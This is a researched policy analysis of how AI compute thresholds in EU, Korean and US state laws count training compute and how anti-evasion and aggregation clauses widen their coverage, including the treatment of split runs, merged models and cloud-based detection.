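# How anti-evasion and aggregation clauses widen the scope of AI compute rules

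## Compute thresholds and why developers could avoid them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which legal duties begin for the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company that trains a model with more computation than that may have to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. A company that stays below the threshold has fewer duties or none. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have all adopted compute thresholds, chiefly to reach frontier models, the most capable models of their time, without burdening others who build software with AI.

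A developer can avoid a compute threshold by arranging its work to stay just under it. Legislators have added anti-circumvention clauses to prevent this. Many of these are aggregation rules, which add together training runs, models, companies or hardware that would each fall below the threshold alone. The clauses tend to extend a law to more people, including some who were not trying to avoid it. The number of such people depends on the details of each clause, especially what the law counts.

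### Training compute

The AI models these laws address each consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data, mostly text cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format AI chips mostly use.

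FLOP measures a total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 10,000 A100s would take a year to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because chips never sustain their rated speed during training.

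Developers can estimate the total before they start:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the active part. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 for the riskiest models and well under the 10^26 that the other jurisdictions use. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

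Developers build a model in stages. The first is pre-training, a long training run on general data. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or handle medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour answers that scored well. Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% of that amount. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures describe 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

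### The thresholds as they stand

The 10^26 threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government of models above the threshold and to share the results of safety tests. Later that year, California used the same number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) (DLA Piper, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as a national model when it announced the signing. New York already had a similar bill awaiting its governor's decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

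New York then amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the figure for the Act as signed. Illinois was also the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill starts the audits in January 2028. Both California's act and New York's could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency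 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU has two compute thresholds. A model above 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Exceeding 10^23 FLOP is an indication that a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. This lower threshold comes from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which will guide enforcement but are not legally binding, unlike the AI Act, which sets the 10^25 threshold.

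South Korea is the least certain entry. The draft decree under its AI Basic Act covered systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute that also met criteria set by the science minister, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the government said in December 2025 it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. One tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, records a final text without the safety provisions. But the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists compute above 10^26 FLOP as one criterion for the extra safety duties, alongside state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The threshold therefore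 probably stands, but crossing it does not by itself determine whether a system is covered.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Dates | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23, indicative, for general-purpose models; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Signed September 29, 2025; effective January 1, 2026 | California Governor's Office; Davis Wright Tremaine |
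| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Amendments signed March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Signed July 6, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 | Morrison Foerster |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further criteria | Effective January 22, 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration |

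In the three states, compute is only the first test. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer in California that meets only the compute test must provide a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A clause that brings a small company over 10^26 therefore imposes much lighter duties on it than the same clause would impose on a large one.

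### Why developers might avoid the line, and how hard it is

All the duties apply once a model crosses the compute threshold. Under New York's act, a large developer with a model just over 10^26 FLOP has to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company whose largest model used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has none of these duties. The incentive to stay under the threshold is strongest for developers whose plans already put them near it. A company that plans to train at ten times the threshold would have to cut its training compute by about 90% to avoid the duties.

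Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule therefore ends up with a weaker model, which regulators have less reason to worry about. They contrast this with a threshold based on test scores, where a developer might lower a model's score without much changing what the model can do.

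Using less compute to stay under a threshold worsens a model much more when the cut is large than when it is small. Researchers have found that prediction error falls roughly as a power of compute, C^(−a), with a small exponent. If a is 0.05, close to the values in early studies, a tenfold cut in compute raises the error by about 12%. Trimming a run from 1.01 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 raises it by about 0.1%, which no user would notice. Any fixed threshold leaves this gap, and an anti-circumvention clause does not close it, because the trimmed model really did use less compute than the threshold.

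More importantly, Heim and Koessler's argument assumes that the model's architecture and training algorithm stay fixed. Several techniques change how much capability a developer gets from each operation. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and acquires some of its ability with relatively little compute. Developers can also generate synthetic data with an existing model, merge the weights of several trained models, or let a finished model compute for longer each time it answers. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction fairly describes developers' motives, but it makes little difference to the regulator, who faces an equally capable model below the threshold in either case.

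Their counting rule widens the gap. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet they would not count the compute used for those improvements. They argue that legislators can allow for such gains when setting the threshold, and that evaluators should test the improved model. But the evaluations they have in mind apply to models that have already crossed the threshold, so a model that starts below it and improves greatly afterwards may never be evaluated.

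A developer can also stay under a threshold without reducing compute, by splitting one workload into two recorded runs or between two related companies. The same operations take place, but the total attributed to any one run or company falls. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. The link between compute and capability gives no protection against it, because the finished model has had as much training as it would have had otherwise. *Training Compute Thresholds* offers no real solution to this problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) later addressed the legal side, keeping the threshold as an easy but imperfect early filter and recommending changes to make it more robust.

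### Four drafting responses and three effects

Drafters have responded in four main ways. They can count the compute used in all stages of a model's training, and sometimes in producing its data, as the EU's recitals suggest. They can treat related companies, or people acting together, as one developer. They can add the compute used to modify an existing model to the compute already used to build it; all three state laws have wording to this effect. And they can cover a distilled student model because of its teacher. New York's first version did this for students that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, and the amended text has no such clause.

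Each of these responses can have three different effects, which a simple count of covered developers would not distinguish. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 into two halves to escape it. A rule that adds the halves together recaptures an evader. Suppose another company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and used the same amount again a year later to improve it. The same rule may cover this company too, which would be incidental coverage, because the company hid nothing and was not trying to avoid the threshold. Heim and Koessler foresaw a version of this when they objected to counting fine-tuning, because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would burden each developer and greatly increase the number of regulated parties.

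The third effect is wider monitoring, including of people who have none of the duties attached to frontier models. To discover that two runs should be counted together, a regulator needs information about runs that are each below the threshold. It may ask cloud companies for records of their customers' computing, and a cautious developer may keep logs to prove that it stayed below the threshold. Besides its threshold for models, Executive Order 14110 had a rule of this kind, which required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, whatever their owners used them for.

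Defenders of anti-circumvention clauses reply that the clauses restore the law's intended scope rather than widen it, because the legislature meant to cover every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in total. This is plainly right for the company that split its training run. For the company that trained its model further a year later, it depends on the legislature's aim. If the legislature was concerned about the capability a model gains from training, the law should cover both companies. If it wanted to regulate firms that set out to build frontier systems, the clause covers the second company by accident.

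Coverage can also grow without an anti-evasion or aggregation clause, as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP model at about $70 million in 2024, and they cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, the same training run would cost about $35 million in 2026, which more companies could afford. California provides for such changes with a yearly review of whether its definition of a frontier model still fits, and the first review is due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Any estimate of how much an anti-circumvention clause widens coverage has to compare the law with and without the clause at the same date, or it will attribute the effects of cheaper computation to the clause.

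## Adding up all the compute behind one model

A compute threshold needs a rule about which computation belongs to a model. If a law counted only the main pre-training run, a developer could move work to before or after that run and stay under the threshold. The EU prevents this by counting cumulatively. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model with them counts as posing systemic risk.

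Article 51(2) does not list what goes into the total. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, includes the computation for everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The detailed method is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

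The Commission published this text on July 18, 2025, when it approved the content as a draft, so the formally adopted wording may differ in places. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists no later step. However, Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to July 18, 2026. The matching day and month suggest that 2026 is a mistake for 2025, but the Commission may have revised the guidelines.

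### What the EU counts

The European Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what counts and what doesn't, but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | Contributes directly to the model |
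| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed the whole batch to select the best samples |
| Training weights that the developer later merges or reuses | Yes | The weights become part of the new model |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
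| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through what the staff learn |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No | None given |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

The exclusion of teacher models is disputed because a student model can get much of its ability from its teacher (see, for example, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*).

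Under the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away the results, it counts none of that compute. These two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data with ten different sets of instructions and trains only on the best batch. All ten batches count if this was a single process of selection, but only one counts if the other nine were failed experiments. The developer used the same amount of compute either way, and it makes the first decision about which description applies.

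The exclusion covers the compute for training a reward model, but doesn't explicitly cover the compute for running it to score answers during reinforcement learning. The general rule seems to include that compute, since the scores directly shape the final model. The compute the model uses to generate those answers probably counts too, because the answers are private data that it then learns from.

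### Two definitions and a wide margin of error

The European Commission defines training compute differently for its two thresholds. For 10^23 FLOP, above which a model is likely to count as general-purpose, providers count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For 10^25 FLOP, they count the cumulative total, so the broader count affects only developers near that threshold. A developer that uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update a model and 5 × 10^22 to generate private data for it uses 1.3 × 10^23 in total, but stays below the lower threshold because only the updates count towards it.

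This spares many small developers some difficult accounting. The Commission also set the lower threshold higher than it had proposed in its consultation. Several of its original reference models came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research, and the Commission decided that these were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

Providers may estimate compute by any method. One option is the earlier formula based on parameters and tokens. Another is to work from the hardware:

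C = number of chips × time in seconds × rated speed × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the developer achieves. The annex gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 hours of chip time on A100s. At a rated speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true total could be above the threshold. The provider must document its assumptions and may not deliberately choose the low end of the range, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that an estimate within this margin was dishonest.

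The choice of method can matter even more than the margin. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission instead left the choice of method to providers, and near the threshold that choice could alone decide whether the law covers a model.

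The exclusions also make the hardware method harder to use. As Erben and colleagues point out, records of chip use do not show how much compute went into each technique. A provider that uses the same chips to train its model, run evaluations and train reward models needs additional records to subtract the compute used for evaluations and reward models.

### A total that can only rise

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through its later development and use. Compute used for further development by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, counts toward the same total, even after the model is on the market. The Commission chose this approach because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Other companies that modify the model face a different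 test, which is generally whether the modification took more than a third of the original compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Under this method, the total can only rise. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 10^24 FLOP on improving it every six months. The fifth update, two and a half years after the first version, takes the total past the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25. A second company trains a new model from scratch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP on each of the same six dates. It uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, more than three times as much, but none of its models crosses the threshold. The first company crosses it because it reused its earlier work, even though it was not evading anything.

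This rule is in some tension with the recital, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". The recital could be read as excluding training after a model's release, or as treating each updated version as having its own deployment, so that everything before that version's release counts. The Commission's approach fits the second reading, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

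The lifecycle rule also creates work for companies below the threshold. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before its large pre-training run begins, because it has already planned and allocated the computing resources by then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should still closely monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, in case the total is going to cross the threshold. The company with the 6 × 10^24 model would therefore keep records for two and a half years before any systemic-risk duties applied to it.

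Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider can argue that it does not deserve the classification. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the provider of an old model that crosses through small updates may have a good case. The Commission will consider test scores and how far the total exceeds 10^25. But the provider bears the burden of proof and must meet the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will also reject any argument that the model is safe because of the provider's precautions. This procedure can remove some models that the rules cover only incidentally, though it burdens the provider.

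### How discarded data can decide coverage

Suppose a developer trains a model of 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then has the model generate another 10^13 tokens of synthetic data. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter that a prediction needs, so this step takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer keeps the best tenth of the tokens and publishes none of them. Finally, it trains the model on about 4.2 trillion more tokens, including the synthetic ones it kept. This takes another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

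| Stage (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Counting all generated data | Counting only kept data | Counting no generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Further training | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

The EU counts the compute used to generate all the data, including data the developer discarded before training, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the EU counted only the compute used to generate the data the developer kept, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, even though the finished model would be the same.

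It makes sense to count the discarded data, because choosing the best tenth usually produces a better training set than keeping everything, and the developer had to generate the rest in order to choose. But the amount discarded depends on how efficient the developer is. Another developer with better instructions for its generator might keep half of 2 × 10^12 tokens. It would have the same 10^12 tokens to train on, perhaps of the same quality, and would add only 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Its total would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, so the rule would cover only the first developer, because it generated its data less efficiently.

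The developer could also fall below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, which would reduce the count to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model. The European Commission does not specify when the data must become public, or whether the developer would also have to publish the discarded samples. Publication may help other researchers, but a company could also use it to avoid the rule. A company that bought private synthetic data from a supplier would need to find out how much data the supplier had generated and discarded.

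The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is about 21% higher than 8.7 × 10^24, so a provider could report the lower figure and still be within the 30% margin of error. A developer with rough records might honestly estimate that it was not covered, even though logging every discarded sample would have shown that it was.

### Merging two models

Merging models produces the clearest mismatch between compute and capability. Suppose a developer creates a model by averaging the parameters of two others that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Averaging takes almost no computation, but under the EU's rule the merged model's total includes the compute used to train both original models, which comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

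Erben and colleagues conclude that adding the full compute of the original models overstates the merged model's capability, because the gains from merging diminish relative to the compute invested. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, doubling the compute of a single training run lowers prediction error by about 3.4%, and merging two models that each used the original amount of compute usually lowers it by less. If the developer trained the two models independently from different random starting points, simply averaging their parameters can produce a model that performs worse than either one, because parameters in the same position serve different functions in the two networks.

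Developers often merge models that share an ancestor, which creates a risk of counting the shared training twice. Suppose two models began as copies of a base model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each received another 10^24 FLOP of specialised training, for a total of 6 × 10^24 each. If the developer counts the base once, the merged model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it adds the two models' totals, it gets 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once, which is clearly the better method because the developer performed that training only once. The Commission's wording is compatible with this method but does not state it explicitly.

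For models that share no ancestor, regulators can either add the compute totals or take the largest. Erben and colleagues discussed this choice for mixture-of-experts models, which contain several specialised subnetworks and use only some of them for each token. If a developer builds one from ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each, the sum is 10^26 and the maximum is 10^25. They preferred the maximum as the default because the combination mostly draws on abilities that the parts already have. They acknowledged that a developer could abuse this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They knew of no evidence that developers did so, and suggested that regulators return to the sum if such evidence appeared.

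Taking the maximum when two unrelated models are merged would give 6 × 10^24 FLOP and leave the merged model uncovered. That figure better reflects the merged model's likely capability. But this method would also let a developer train two halves of a planned model separately and then combine them, which cumulative counting should prevent. A reasonable compromise would be to use the maximum unless the developer planned from the start to merge the parts. Regulators would then have to investigate the developer's plans, and some developers routinely merge parallel branches of training for technical reasons.

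### Narrower counts and special exemptions

Major AI developers proposed a narrower method through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024). Like the EU's method, it counts all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision, and excludes calculations repeated only to save memory. Both methods let developers estimate compute from either the model's design or the hardware.

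The Frontier Model Forum also excludes discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It does not address synthetic data, but the same reasoning would exclude samples that a developer generated and threw away. That would reduce the total for the model in the earlier example to at most 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Forum would also let developers ignore small components of the calculation that together change the total by less than 5%, and report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months.

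In some cases, the Forum's method is as broad as the EU's. Both count all the compute behind a combination of independently trained models if the developer trains the result further. If the developer only runs several models together in one product, the Forum counts each separately. A plain average of two models, with no further training, falls between these cases, so a developer might be able to avoid the larger total by leaving out a short final round of training. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow method because they would bear the duties that follow from a higher count, but this does not make their technical arguments wrong.

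Erben and colleagues take a position between the Forum's and the Commission's. They would include by default all computation that updates the final model's parameters, and would also include computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state, such as games the model plays against itself. They would exclude computation used to generate synthetic data that a developer could equally use to train other models, whether or not the data is public. They recognise that this exclusion conflicts with recital 111, which explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

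They also propose that, unless the regulator asks, developers should not have to track minor activities in detail if these together make up less than 20% of the total compute. In the earlier example, generating the synthetic data accounts for 19% of the total, so even a rule that counted such data in principle could overlook it. The proposal would reduce paperwork considerably, but when a model is near the threshold, an activity that accounts for 19% of its compute can determine whether the rule covers it.

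Another approach is to count broadly and then exempt work that the law should not discourage. The exemption could cover the compute behind openly available material, such as a public model or dataset, because a developer that builds on this material did not pay for that compute and may be unable to measure it. But an unlimited exemption would be easy to exploit. A company could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, release it openly, and then leave that compute out of its total when it used another 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a successor. Excluding a developer's own recent open releases from the exemption would close this loophole, since the company would still have to count the first 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

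The European Commission's rule on public synthetic data has no such exception, so the developer in the earlier example could reduce its total by publishing. The EU is stricter about a provider's own models. The lifecycle rule and the rule on reused weights would add the two 9 × 10^24 amounts together whether or not the company had released the first model.

Safety work is another candidate for exemption, because a company close to the threshold may do less training to make its model refuse dangerous requests if that compute counts. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because developers cannot clearly separate training that makes a model safer from training that makes it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, for instance, can do both. The Commission's narrower exclusion avoids most of this difficulty. Evaluations and red-teaming do not count because they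 do not change the model, but if the developer then trains on the results, that training counts.

### Capability or effort

The EU's presumption is meant to identify models with advanced capabilities, but a broad count mainly measures how much computation the developer's chips did, and capabilities can improve with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe an open model called Tülu 405B, whose developers used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train it on preferred answers. This was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original model, yet the average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a small model whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of its original compute. No method of counting compute would reflect how important these gains are.

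The compute the EU counts does not consistently match what it adds to a model's capability. The EU leaves out failed experiments, which can teach a research team how to build a much better model, and reward models, though a good one can greatly improve another model's answers. It includes discarded samples and the full training of merged weights, even where these contribute little. The boundary therefore also depends on which computation belongs to a particular model and on what a provider can measure.

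Cohere, itself an AI developer, objects to compute thresholds more broadly in *The Limits of Thresholds*. It argues that they may direct scrutiny at models that are no riskier than those below the line, and may encourage developers to manipulate their totals instead of addressing risks. The first problem is a reason to count less compute, because the developers in the examples who filtered their data heavily or kept improving an old model gained little capability for the compute that brought them over the threshold. The risk of manipulation, however, is a reason to count more, because developers can move computation into whatever a rule leaves out.

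Parameter updates can account for very little of the compute used to develop a model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of this computation, even though the program's skill depended on it. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language models now also learn from their own answers through reinforcement learning. Under such a rule, a developer could generate many more answers, train on a relatively small, carefully selected set, and leave most of its compute uncounted.

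Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion reduces capability does not apply to this developer, who moves compute to an uncounted activity without using less of it. The case for counting a model's own practice and private data generation is therefore strong, even though doing so brings in some developers who generate data for ordinary technical reasons. The case for adding the full totals of unrelated merged models is weaker, because the sum overstates what merging achieves and the rule may discourage merging, a useful technique.

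For most models, these choices make no difference. Erben and colleagues note that even a large overestimate might turn a total of 2 × 10^25 into 4 × 10^25, while the thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart. The counting rule matters for models within perhaps a factor of two of a threshold. Erben and colleagues would raise the current threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think it captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. No developer in these examples would then be covered under any counting method, but developers with totals close to 10^26 would face the same uncertainty.

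## Treating split training runs and related companies as one

Cumulative counting determines which computation belongs to a model, but a developer can still split a training run so that no single record covers all of it. It can stop the run and later resume from the saved weights (the trained parameters). It can spread the run across several accounts or cloud companies, so that each handles only part of the work. It can also divide the run between legal entities, such as two subsidiaries of the same parent.

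When compute is counted cumulatively, splitting a training run over time or between accounts does not lower the legal total, but it makes the total harder for an outsider to work out. Splitting a run between companies can also change the legal result, because duties fall on a "developer" or "provider" and that result depends on whether the companies count as one.

### What links the parts

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and passes the weights to company B, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. A law with a threshold of 10^26 could count the two runs as one because they train the same weights, because the same owner controls both companies, or because the companies agreed to work together.

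Shared weights show that there is only one model. The definition of shared weights has to include both weights that two sites exchange during training and finished weights that one site hands to the other. But shared weights do not show that A and B planned anything together, because many companies build on openly released models without dealing with the original developer.

Common control usually means that one company can direct the other, or that a third can direct both. Common control alone is too broad a test for adding training runs together. If a conglomerate's car division and medical division each train an unrelated model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a rule that added the runs together would put the group above a 10^26 threshold only because the divisions share an owner, even though neither model exceeds it. Control can also be hard to judge. Cloud companies hold large minority stakes in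 AI developers, and whether such a stake amounts to control depends on voting rights and contracts.

A clause based on agreements can cover independent companies, but it has to specify what they agreed to do, because contracts to rent chips or license data are also agreements and don't make the suppliers joint developers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "person" broadly to include a group of persons acting in concert.

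A narrower clause could require shared weights and either common control or an agreement to train the model. This would treat A and B as one, but leave out the conglomerate and the company that downloaded an open model. The clause would also need to set a date for testing control. Suppose B bought A a year after A's run and then improved A's model. The two runs would be added together if the test applied to control today, but not if it applied to control at the time of each run.

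### Searching for the parts

Finding a model like the one A and B trained requires examining runs below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud companies do this, mostly with data they already collect. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest flagging workloads from about 10^24 FLOP, which would catch a run split into as many as 100 equal parts.

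The difference between the two figures is easier to see in hours of chip time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, it performs:

989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours and 10^26 takes about 56 million. A customer with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in 23 days and 10^26 in more than six years. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, which would put the cost of 10^24 at about $700,000.

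Some customers would be flagged well below 10^24. Seferis and Fist's system checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. If all three are high, or the customer has declared that the job is training, the system labels it as training. Otherwise, if any of the three is high, it labels the job as potential training.

Seferis and Fist would set the limit on operations per second so low that a developer below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. If that training run takes 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 2,100 H100s at 50% utilisation. A company that rented 2,200 H100s for a single day would exceed it, even though the job would use less than 10^23 FLOP.

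The system then adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged a lot of data, which is a reasonable sign that they belonged to one run. It combines jobs that ran one after another without checking whether they shared weights. A company that trained 100 unrelated models in succession, each with 10^24 FLOP, would reach a total of 10^26 and face an inspection, though none of its models came near the threshold. A high average speed would also lead to an inspection, whatever the total. Checking for shared weights would make the search more precise, but cloud companies would have to look at customers' code and files, which they avoid for privacy reasons.

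Customers that use between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP include developers of mid-sized models, companies that fine-tune very large ones, publicly funded research groups, and companies that only run models. At two operations per active parameter per token, a service running a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after processing 5 trillion tokens.

Scientific simulations can also meet one of the tests, because fast connections alone are enough for a flag, and weather, climate and physics programs often run for long periods on many closely connected machines. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at roughly a fifteenth of the speed given above. Seferis and Fist's system uses a job's theoretical operations. If a cloud company calculated these from chip time and the usual AI speed, it could record such a simulation as about 15 times its actual size.

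Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. They assume false alarms would not be too burdensome, since only a few companies can pay for frontier training. This is reasonable for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about 1% as much, so far more customers can afford one.

They support their design by reasoning through scenarios and report no trial on real cloud workloads, so nobody knows how many innocent customers the system would flag. They point out that public datasets on cloud workloads do not represent frontier training, so researchers would need data from cloud companies to find out.

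### Identifying cloud customers

A cloud company can add up a customer's jobs only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report transactions that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

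The identity checks would have reached many more people than the reports on AI training. They would have applied to foreign customers who opened or kept an account, however little computing they did, because the proposal was also meant to combat ordinary hacking and espionage. To find out who was foreign, a cloud company would probably have had to ask its American customers too. Cloud companies could have applied for an exemption if they had a good programme against abuse. In an earlier consultation, respondents told the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies usually collected only an email address and a payment method. Some thought capable attackers would get around any check.

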